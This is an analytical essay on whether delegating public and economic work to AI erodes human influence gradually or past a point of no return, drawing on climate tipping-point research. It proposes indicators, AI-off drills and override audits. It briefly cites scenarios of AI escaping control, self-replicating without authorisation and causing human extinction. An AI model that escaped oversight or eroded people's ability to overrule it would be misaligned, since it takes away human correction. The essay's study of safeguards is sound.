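A narrower range of possible thresholds makes each chip more valuable to its buyer. With these payoffs, buying a chip pays for itself if the range is no more than about 16 chips wide, for example from 142 to 158. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested whether cooperation changes at such a dividing line. The results strongly supported the prediction that groups succeed when uncertainty is small and fail when it is large.

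Delegation poses a harder problem than any of these games because nobody knows how likely each possible threshold is. Even the players with an uncertain threshold knew that every value from 100 to 200 was equally likely. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that cooperation suffered most when players knew neither the threshold nor the odds. Groups did better when members signalled early that they would contribute and shared the burden fairly.

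A threshold helps people coordinate only if they can agree on where it is, at least to within a narrow range. Convincing governments that a point of no return exists would therefore not be enough to make them stop before it. Experiments in which students play for a few euros are weak evidence about governments, which negotiate for years and can punish one another, but this reasoning doesn't depend on who the players are.

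### What existing red lines cover

AI governance already has thresholds, but they mostly concern what a model can do or what someone may use it for. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people and many organisations backed in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its examples include AI control over nuclear launches, mass surveillance and AI systems that copy themselves without human authorisation. The nuclear example limits delegation, but only for one kind of decision. A country could follow every prohibition on the list and still let AI run its welfare offices, schools and tax authority.

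The leading developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and require stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. In their 2025 versions, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covered harmful manipulation. The thresholds for AI research are the most relevant to delegation, but they depend on whether a model could do the work, not on how much of it a company has handed over. None of these frameworks set a limit on measures such as Anthropic's ratio of agent hours to employee hours.

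Capability thresholds leave a gap because delegation can grow without any new capability. If ten thousand offices adopt last year's model, no developer crosses a threshold. In the models by Acemoglu and colleagues and by Park and colleagues, better AI can trigger collapse, but the relevant capability is skill at ordinary work, such as giving good medical advice. Improvement in that skill would count as a success under a safety framework.

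European data protection law comes closer to regulating delegation itself. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right applies to each decision separately, so it fits the continuous view better, and it doesn't limit the total number of automated decisions. The United Arab Emirates' plan sets a numerical goal for delegation across a whole government, rather than a limit.

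### Benchmarks as a compromise

A government could set a benchmark for delegation without knowing any threshold, as countries did with 1.5 °C of warming. It might require that people make at least 40% of the decisions in each major public service, or that every hospital be able to work for a week without AI. The second rule is easier to justify because it directly tests whether people can still take the work back.

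A benchmark gives people a number to agree on, which an uncertain threshold does not. But it lacks the automatic penalty that made the known threshold so effective in the experiments. If a group in the version without a threshold had agreed on 150 chips, each player could still have saved money by buying fewer. A law can supply the penalty. If it took €15 from every player whenever the group fell short of 150, players would face the same incentives as with the known threshold. Fines on offices or firms could work this way within a country, but for a rule between countries, governments would have to agree on the penalty as well as the number.

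One objection to limits is that people will use everything the limit allows. Tradable permits make this almost certain, because a firm that delegates less than its permits allow can sell the rest to one that wants to delegate more. This does no harm on the threshold view if the safety margin is wide enough, but it does on the continuous view, because delegation below the limit also adds risk. A charge on every step answers this objection by giving each office a reason to stop before the limit. Weitzman points out that a price combined with a floor and a ceiling on quantity can always do at least as well as a price or a fixed quantity alone, since each is a special case of the combination. The limit also protects people if the government has set the charge too low.

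The opposite objection is that politically acceptable measures, like the ten-cent tax on a permit application, will be too small to change anyone's behaviour. Small measures can still be useful if someone strengthens them later. That may become harder as people lose influence, so a government could write the increases into the law from the start, so that the charge or the amount of required practice rises each year unless parliament votes to stop it.

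## Warning signs under each view

Suppose two tax offices each leave 60% of their decisions to AI. One could go back to having people make those decisions within a week, while the other has lost everyone who knew how. On the continuous view, both offices are equally concerning, and an observer should watch how much they delegate and how fast that is rising. On the threshold view, the amount delegated is not very informative, and the observer should look for evidence that an office, or a whole society, is losing its ability to recover.

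### Indicators for the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the three systems they discuss. For the economy, they would track labour's share of income, AI's share, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest the proportion of widely consumed content that AI creates and the depth of people's relationships with AI. For the state, they suggest the complexity of legislation, AI's role in courts, policy and security, and how far democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. Most of these indicators measure levels, so they fit the continuous view better.

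Economists have tracked labour's share of income for decades, but national accounts count AI's earnings as part of the return on capital. Firms rarely disclose how many decisions AI makes for them or how much their agents spend. Anthropic's ratio of agent hours to employee hours is a rare figure from inside a company. Wilmers and colleagues also found that the company has been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions. On the threshold view, this could be more worrying than the ratio, because today's juniors are the people who could take the work back in ten years.

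In culture, two plausible indicators can give very different results. Deezer's figures show that AI supplies much of the new music but draws few of the streams. Kulveit and colleagues focus on widely consumed content, which would favour counting streams.

The political indicators are harder to interpret. *Complex societies and the growth of the law* (Katz et al., 2020) found that federal legislation in the United States and Germany grew substantially in size and interconnection between 1994 and 2018. AI could not have written much of that legislation, so growing complexity is not by itself evidence of AI's involvement. The closest thing to a measure of democratic influence is a 2014 study in which Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public preferences with policy outcomes on 1,779 questions and found that average citizens had little or no independent influence. Critics replied that middle-income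 and rich Americans wanted the same thing on about nine in ten of the questions, which makes it hard to separate the influence of the two groups. The data covered two decades, so a similar study of AI's effects might not produce a result until very late.

### What people hand over in conversation

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product. It considers a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Transcripts rarely reveal someone's real values, so the study mostly rates the potential for each of these three problems, from none to severe. Asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild, and handing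 over many decisions in different areas of life as severe.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software. There were also signs that people had actually adopted distorted beliefs (0.048% of conversations) or acted against their values (0.018%). Some had sent a partner a message Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. These rates are probably too low, since cases were counted only if people revealed the problem in the same conversation.

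In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the mix of users who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that tracked only customer satisfaction could mistake the rise for an improvement.

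The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately. The AI model that rated the conversations came within one severity level of human raters over 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The study also measures what happens to people rather than what they could still do alone. Sharma and colleagues do not consider a sailor disempowered if they have GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in celestial navigation in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. Under the threshold view, losing an unused fallback like this is a warning sign that observers should look for.

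Anthropic's usage data show how unreliable a short trend can be. The January Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026) tracked "directive" conversations, in which a user hands over a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth. Their share on Claude.ai rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August. At that rate, it would have reached about 44% in November, but it fell to 32%. The March report, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), found a further slight shift towards collaboration in February. People who had used Claude for at least six months were also less likely than newer users to delegate outright, although those who stay that long may differ from those who leave.

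Meanwhile, work has been moving to products built for agents. In June, Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5 and found it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the chat products. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated the same tasks more fully in Claude Code. Total delegation can therefore rise even if it stays flat within each product. For example, if 32% of chat sessions and 80% of agent sessions were directive, an increase in agent sessions from 20% to 50% of all sessions would raise the overall directive share from 42% to 56%.

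### Measuring power instead of use

People can delegate more to AI without losing influence. The blog post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed metrics do not separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. For example, programmers who let AI write all their code may control more than before. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 everyday and work scenarios. It found that they distinguished between four things that a single measure of delegation mixes together: how much of a task AI should carry out, how closely they would collaborate with it, how far it should lead, and who should keep authority.

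In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) present an Agent Delegability Index, which measures how much work people could delegate to AI agents and so shows how much room delegation has to grow. They had two language models rate 18,796 work tasks and weighted the results by employment in 146 countries. They estimate that people could delegate 35.2% of the world's working time at least in part, but only 2.5% in full. Human raters who judged 300 of the tasks largely agreed with the models. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes to combine several dimensions of power into one indicator of how power shifts among the groups that build, use and are affected by AI. Such an indicator could stay steady even if one group lost its last means of objecting.

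Moon and Boudreaux come closer to measuring influence itself. They would count decisive coalitions, meaning groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. In an invented example, a city's five officials have one vote each and decide by majority, and the city gives an AI system a growing number of votes.

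| AI's votes | Minimal coalitions | Minimal coalitions without the AI | Officials needed to outvote the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | (no AI) |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | impossible |

With six votes, the AI alone forms the only minimal coalition. If that held for every decision, the city would have reached what Moon and Boudreaux identify as the end state of the process. The AI gains votes evenly, but the officials lose the power to outvote it at a definite point, when it gets its fifth vote. Counting votes would miss officials who could outvote the AI but always follow its advice. Moon and Boudreaux also warn that AI could shape which options reach people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence.

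*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index for one person with an AI adviser. The index is what the person could originally have attained alone minus what they can now expect to attain with the adviser, both judged by the person's original goals. If someone could have reached 70 points alone and can now expect 60, the index is 10. If an excellent adviser raises the expectation to 85, the index is −15, even if the person could now reach only 40 alone. The paper also tracks what people can still secure by their own choices, and in its model this falls as the adviser's influence grows. For an observer who worries about a point of no return, the fall from 70 to 40 matters more than the index.

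### When a system recovers more slowly

Lake and climate researchers have a method for detecting lost resilience before a collapse. It relies on critical slowing down, which happens near some tipping points.

1. A stable system returns to normal after a small disturbance because some force pulls it back.
2. As the system approaches the tipping point, that force weakens and recovery takes longer.
3. New disturbances then arrive before the old ones have faded. They pile up, so the system swings more widely and its variance rises.
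4. Each state also resembles the previous one more closely, so autocorrelation, the correlation between successive measurements, rises too.

Suppose the invented housing office normally has a steady backlog, and half of any excess remains a week later. A surge of 100 applications shrinks to 50, then 25, and falls below 10 in four weeks. If 90% of the excess remained each week, falling below 10 would take 22 weeks. Suppose also that random events push the backlog up or down each week, with a standard deviation of 10 applications. If a fraction *φ* of the excess remains each week, the variance of the backlog is 10² / (1 − *φ*²). As *φ* goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from 133 to 526, and the correlation between successive weeks rises from 0.5 to 0.9. An observer could see both changes without knowing anything about the office's staff.

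Battu's equation for lost skill shows what this might look like for a whole profession. The table uses the earlier example, in which capacity decays by 10% a year when nobody explores. In the version with a threshold, capacity collapses when exploration falls below 28.6%.

| Exploration | Capacity, with threshold | Years for a small setback to halve, with threshold | Years for a small setback to halve, no threshold |
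|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 0.82 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 14 | 2.3 |
| 29% | 0.57 | 29 | 2.4 |

As exploration drops from 50% to 30%, capacity falls by less than a third, but recovery takes seven times as long. Recovery time is therefore a far more sensitive warning sign than capacity. It also lengthens a little when there is no threshold, so slower recovery alone does not prove that a collapse is near.

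The method has worked in a lake. Carpenter and colleagues (2011) slowly added predatory fish to one lake, measured often and compared the results with those from an undisturbed neighbouring lake. They saw statistical warnings more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

The Atlantic overturning circulation has none of these advantages, and scientists have measured it directly only since 2004. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020. They found rising variance and autocorrelation and estimated that the circulation would collapse around 2057, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095. The estimate assumes that these temperatures track the circulation and that it is moving steadily towards one particular type of tipping point. When Ben-Yami and colleagues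 (2024) applied the method to other temperature records and other indirect measures of the circulation, the predicted dates ran from 2050 to 8065. They also stressed that early records are patchy and that filling the gaps can change the statistics the method relies on. Their results leave little reason to trust the 2057 date, though they do not show that the circulation is safe.

Critical slowing down gives no warning if a large shock tips a system that was not close to its threshold. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfús Johnsen argued in 2010 that the abrupt warmings of the last ice age came without any such slowing down, probably because random fluctuations set them off. The method can also fail if conditions change faster than the system can respond, as they might in a government that hands half its work to AI in two years.

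Most social records are too short to show warning signs reliably. With one skill test a year, it would take about 40 years of results at each level to reliably tell 50% exploration from 30%, and about 300 years to tell 50% from 40%. Testing more often would help only a little, because setbacks take years to fade. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that methods like time-series forecasting might reveal disempowerment before the worst effects, but these methods would first need a suitable data series.

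Backlogs and waiting times look more promising, since many offices record them daily and researchers could compare a thousand offices instead of waiting for centuries of data from one. But they reflect what people and AI achieve together. If AI clears every surge quickly, the backlog returns to normal faster and faster while the staff forget how to clear it themselves. The office would then seem to be getting safer when it was becoming more dependent on AI, unless someone measured recovery with the AI switched off.

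### Testing influence before people need it

A ministry that has not overruled its AI system for five years may agree with it, or may have lost the ability to object. Its records would look the same in both cases. Officials could find out only by trying to overrule the system, perhaps in a crisis, when it is too late to rebuild that ability. The remedy is to try earlier, when a failed attempt would do little harm.

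The simplest test is a drill in which an office switches off its AI for a day and records how long it takes to restore normal service. If that time grows from three days to five and then to eleven in successive years, the office is becoming less able to recover, and nobody has to infer this from decades of fluctuations. The drill should be unannounced, because staff who know the date can prepare. Important services would need an emergency backup so that nobody loses a home or misses treatment because of the test.

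A short drill shows whether people can cope, but they may cope by postponing the hard cases. In a trial reversal, an office takes back a whole function for several months, including the hard cases and the training of new staff. Choosing the offices by lot would stop managers from volunteering only their best ones. Even then, one office can borrow experts from its neighbours, so a successful trial does not prove that all offices could take the work back at once. Moon and Boudreaux argue that, besides individual expertise, reversing course requires institutional knowledge and working forums for deliberation, neither of which a test of caseworkers would measure.

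Park and colleagues propose distinguishing threshold models from models of simple decline by checking whether people recover after AI is removed. Models of simple decline predict a return towards the old level. Park and colleagues find preliminary support in the Turkish school experiment, but it tested students without AI only once, so it could not show whether they recovered. An informative trial would test the same people several times after AI was removed.

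Skilled staff also need the power to act. An audit could list every important decision and check who may legally overrule the AI, who has access to the system, and whether those people have enough time and information to disagree. For example, out of 200 decisions, officials might have the legal right to overrule 150, the necessary access for 90, and a successful override on record for 12. The auditors should then attempt some overrides themselves, since officials may no longer have the password for an override that hasn't been used in years.

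*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests planting cases that human overseers should flag, to find out whether they are merely rubber-stamping the AI's decisions. An official who catches all of 30 planted cases could still be missing nearly 10% of such errors in the long run. A reply to the post adds that overseers who spot a problem can still fail for institutional reasons, such as fear of liability or a slow response from their organisation. A fair test would therefore also check whether anyone corrects the decision.

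### False alarms and missed alarms

On the continuous view, a false alarm means giving up some useful delegation for a while, and a missed alarm means extra harm until someone notices. People can correct both mistakes. If there is a point of no return, they may never be able to correct a missed alarm, so they should act on weaker evidence.

Acting on an alarm is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* is the extra cost of ignoring a true one. If *F* is €1 billion and *M* is €3 billion, a government should act when the probability is above 25%. If the loss would be permanent and *M* is €99 billion, the threshold falls to 1%.

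When a danger is rare, even a sensitive test will give mostly false alarms. Suppose a society has a 1% chance of being close to a threshold in any given year, and a test detects 90% of such cases but also gives a false alarm in 10% of safe years. Over 1,000 years, the test would give nine true alarms and 99 false ones, so any single alarm has about an 8% chance of being true. An 8% chance is enough to justify action on the threshold view but not on the continuous one. There would also be a 65% chance of at least one false alarm in ten safe years, and people may start to ignore the alarms.

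A second test that takes little effort makes the choice easier. If a positive result led to a drill that was equally accurate and made its errors independently, two positive results would raise the probability of danger to 45%, enough to justify action under either view. However, the drill would miss a tenth of the true cases that the first test had caught. The tests also have to come early. If an office needs three years to train new caseworkers, an alarm one year before the last experts retire is of little use.

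Drills are also useful when the alarm was false, because staff practise during them. In Park and colleagues' simulations, periodic AI failures left people with 2.7 times as much capability. The exact figure depends on their uncertain model, but any skill that practice maintains should benefit.

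## Urgency under each view

A government that believes a warning about delegation still has to decide whether to act this year or in five years. That choice depends on how much worse things become while it waits. How urgent the problem feels to voters may depend more on the warning's wording.

### What a year of delay costs

Delay does more harm if each further step adds more risk, if people take the steps faster, or if the steps become harder to reverse. Suppose each percentage point of delegation adds 0.5 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. A year's delay then adds one percentage point of risk if delegation rises by two points a year, and five if it rises by ten.

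Delegation can become harder to reverse even if it is frozen at its present level. Suppose an office hands over no further tasks, but the cost of taking its work back, €10 million today, rises by 15% a year as experienced staff retire. In five years, the cost would be about €20 million.

The table compares three beliefs about a society that is at 40% delegation and adds two percentage points a year. All three imply a 30% probability of catastrophe if delegation reaches 100%. In one, the risk is spread evenly over the remaining 60 points. In the other two, there is a 30% chance that a point of no return exists, and that point is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range shown. Each figure is the risk the society takes on before it stops delegating further.

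| Delay before stopping | Even risk | Point of no return between 85% and 95% | Point of no return between 40% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 0 | 6% |
| 5 years | 5% | 0 | 30% |
| 25 years | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| 30 years | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A five-year delay is far worse under the near threshold than under the even risk, and far worse under the even risk than under the distant threshold. A government therefore learns little about how soon to act from knowing only whether a risk is continuous or has a threshold. Under the near threshold, the next five years matter enormously, but after that the threshold is no longer a reason to hold back from delegating.

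Governments also need time to stop delegating. At two percentage points a year, society reaches 85% in 22.5 years, so a government that needs five years to pass laws and train staff could wait 17.5 years before starting. At the pace the United Arab Emirates plans for its federal work, about 25 percentage points a year, society would reach 85% in less than two years, and a five-year programme that began today would finish too late to keep it out of the dangerous range.

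### Do tipping points alarm people?

Climate researchers have tested whether warnings about tipping points worry people more than warnings about gradual change, and have found a small difference at best. In an experiment published in 2022, Formanski and colleagues divided 381 people in Germany into four groups. One group read that temperatures would rise steadily if emissions continued, and saw a straight-line graph. Another read that warming would pass tipping points and bring abrupt changes, and saw a curve that steepened. A third read a general warning, and the fourth read nothing.

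People who had read about tipping points thought abrupt changes more likely, rating them 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in the steady-warming group. But they were no more worried about climate change, and felt no less able to do something about it. Participants could pledge part of a €50 voucher they might win to environmental organisations, and both groups that saw a graph pledged about €7 more than people who had read nothing. Women and graduates were heavily overrepresented, and participants were already worried, which left little room for a warning to increase their worry.

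In *Missing the (tipping) point*, Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024) found that a short text about tipping points raised concern among 851 Norwegian adults very slightly, by 0.09 points on a five-point scale. A text about climate change in general left concern unchanged. Beforehand, only 13% could name a correct example or feature of a tipping point. People mentioned irreversibility more than any other feature, and Nadeau and colleagues suggest that permanent loss may worry people more than rapid change. If so, warning that delegation may cause permanent loss could be more effective than warning that it may cause a sudden collapse.

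Tipping points may also make people more pessimistic about what anyone can do. Bellamy surveyed 1,773 people in Britain for *Public perceptions of climate tipping points* (2023) and found that 28.8% expected humanity to respond effectively to climate change, but only 20.0% expected this for tipping points. Kopp and colleagues cite this survey when they argue that tipping points are a poor way to motivate people. But Bellamy did not test how hearing about tipping points affects people. Much of the gap also reflects uncertainty, since the share expecting an ineffective response was only three points higher for tipping points, while the share answering "don't know" was five points higher. Majorities supported all six responses Bellamy listed, from 56% for artificially cooling the planet to 83% for energy efficiency.

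Deadlines have done somewhat better in experiments. University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action* describes a study by Kohl and Stenhouse with more than 1,000 participants. Some read a news article that gave a deadline for action, some read one that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it, and a control group read nothing. Readers of either article felt more able to do something about climate change than the control group. Only the deadline article raised support for political action, and Kohl found no sign that it made people give up. However, these comparisons are all with the control group, so they don't show that the deadline article worked better than the one refuting it.

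A problem can also feel more urgent even when nothing about it has changed. King's College London's *Is that the time?* (2026) reports research by Tetik and Faro in which a threat "within 20 years" felt closer than the same threat "by 2046". According to London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change*, an article attracted 25% more engagement when the wording gave the time left instead of the date.

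Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, found a similar effect with graphs. They showed 799 people the history of a fictional town's winters, either as average temperatures or as a record of whether the lake had frozen each year. The trends were equally strong, but people who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 among those who saw temperatures. In a follow-up experiment, 73% of those who saw lake data thought they had spotted a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, although neither set of data contained one. A yearly record of whether a hospital could work for a week without AI might alarm people more than a chart of how much it delegates, but it could also make a gradual decline in that ability look like a threshold.

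Persuading people to give money or effort is harder than changing their attitudes. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* found six messages that moved Americans' attitudes by one to four percentage points, and none that increased donations. In Scientific American, researchers describe an international test of 11 climate messages. MediaPost's *Climate change messaging* reports that the test's doom-and-gloom message made people less willing to put effort into a tree-planting task.

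### Deadlines that pass

The best-known climate deadline came from a loose reading of a scientific report. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, concluded that warming would probably reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate. Newspapers took the earliest year and announced that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe. Roz Pidcock, a former head of communications for one of the panel's working groups, told The ORB that 2030 had never been part of its messaging. She recalls that the media first used the date as a deadline for halving emissions. It later took on another meaning, and a University of Central Florida article describes the 12 years as the time left before a "tipping point of no-return".

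Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, argue that people who face a tight deadline look for ways to extend it. Governments could redefine success to allow a temporary overshoot, or cool the planet artificially while they continue to emit. Similarly, a ministry that has to leave 40% of its decisions to people could count every case where a clerk clicks "approve" on the AI's recommendation as a human decision. They also worry that governments will focus on the numerical target and neglect fairness, and that talk of an emergency could help justify authoritarian measures. Cole and Constantino (2023), in *The Effects of Communication about Climate Tipping Points on Collective Climate Action*, registered an experiment that would test part of this by measuring whether news about tipping points makes people more willing to sacrifice civil liberties.

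Deadlines can also expire without any visible disaster. In August 2008 the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, announced that the world had 100 months to avoid climatic disaster. When the time ran out, Hulme (2016) asked in *Deadline-ism* what it was now too late for. In 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy set a new three-year deadline, and Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) looked back on it as it passed.

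When a deadline passes, people might decide that the scientists were wrong, which is the loss of credibility that Kopp and colleagues fear, or they might believe that it really is too late. *I have no future* calls this second belief climate doomism and argues that the despair it produces undermines action. Elisabeth Gilmore, one of Kopp's co-authors, says in *Scientists Question the Use of “Tipping Point” Metaphor in Climate Change Discussions* (Golugula, 2024) that many people seem to regard 1.5 °C as a limit after which cutting emissions is no longer worthwhile.

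The experiments by Formanski and by Kohl give little support to the fear of fatalism. But they measured reactions to a single message about a future danger, so they do not show how people respond once a deadline has passed. It is somewhat reassuring that the 12-year deadline helped inspire school strikes around the world less than three years after the 100 months ran out, though many of the strikers would have been too young to remember the earlier countdown.

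There is also a good case for deadlines. HotWhopper's *Don't kill climate deadlines* (2019) argues that people need timelines and targets to plan. Asayama and colleagues concede that a shortage of time helps people focus, and Kopp and colleagues accept precise targets as milestones. A date also lets people check whether a promise was kept. Anyone can check in 2030 whether every hospital has shown that it can work for a week without AI, whereas nobody can prove that a minister has broken a promise to "preserve human oversight". Setting a date for an action is enough to get this benefit. The loss of credibility comes mainly from setting dates for a disaster, and nobody can confidently say when delegation would lead to one.

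### Why gradual harm is easy to postpone

If every step matters equally, this year is no more important than next year, and a government can always find a reason to start later. Suppose a programme to maintain human skills costs €10 billion whenever it begins, each year of delay does €1 billion of lasting harm, and the government gives costs in future years only 80% of the weight of this year's. Starting now costs €10 billion. Starting next year costs €11 billion including the harm, but the government counts that as only €8.8 billion today, so it waits. A year later it faces the same choice and waits again, each time intending to start the next year. After ten years, the delay has done €10 billion of harm, as much as the programme would have cost.

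Suppose that delay does no harm until the end of the tenth year, when it causes a loss of €100 billion. In that last year, the government values the loss at €80 billion and acts. If it knows where the threshold is, it therefore starts the programme, but only at the last moment. If the threshold was actually at the end of the eighth year, the government acts too late.

Democracies often need a visible crisis before they change course. Kopp and colleagues call such crises focusing events, and Kopp, speaking to Grist, cited the money New York City spent on climate adaptation after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Neither a slow loss of influence nor a point of no return that passes unnoticed would provide such a crisis. A long failure of a widely used AI service might be visible enough to prompt a change, especially if officials already had a plan for reducing their dependence on it.

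People who hold the continuous view can also set deadlines for decisions. If a ministry renews its AI contract every three years, the law could require the ministry to show before each renewal that its staff can still do the work. Officials would then have a date to prepare for without anyone having to predict a disaster.

### Last chances and small steps in the debate about AI

The Global Call for AI Red Lines set a deadline of the end of 2026 and urged governments to act before the chance for meaningful intervention was gone. The deadline is for reaching an agreement and does not predict a disaster on 1 January 2027. Campaigners chose the date, and governments did not promise to meet it. If it passes without an agreement, the campaigners will have to explain why there is still time, as climate campaigners did in 2016 and 2020.

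In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a small committee has to decide in late 2027 whether to slow down AI development or race ahead, and racing leads to human extinction. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, and he estimated that AI would be as capable as people around 2030. He and his colleagues had said from the outset that it might take longer, but because the title names a year, readers can easily mistake the revision for a failed prediction.

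Other warnings give no dates, so they never expire, but nobody can check them either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity will get only one try at building superhuman AI safely. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing such AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which counts AI among its concerns, set its symbolic Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, compared with seven minutes in 1947.

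Most of these warnings concern very capable AI that escapes human control, so they are little help in judging how soon people might lose influence through delegation. Park and colleagues do address delegation and claim a threshold of 0.85, but by their own estimates AI has already passed it. Such a precise figure can backfire, because a reader who takes it literally may conclude either that it is too late or that the warning was wrong.

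Gradualists disagree with each other about urgency. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to transform the economy over decades and argue for making society more resilient instead of imposing drastic limits on AI. Moon and Boudreaux, and Kulveit and colleagues, also describe gradual change but see it as dangerous. The disagreement is over how much harm each step does and whether people will correct course, the same two factors that determined the harm from delay in the table.

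There is less evidence on how such messages affect opinion about AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which still worried people more. But these experiments compared different dangers. To compare the two views of delegation, researchers would have to describe the same danger to some participants as growing with every step and to others as approaching a point of no return, then measure support for a costly policy. They could also tell some participants that an earlier deadline had already passed.

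Polls do not show which of these views people hold. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. People could give that answer because they fear a point of no return, expect a slow decline, or are tired of chatbots.

The Emirates' two-year plan shows how a deadline can be useful, because the government that set it can be held to it. This deadline is for delegating more work to AI, but campaigners could ask the same government to set another, by which each ministry must prove that its staff can take the work back.
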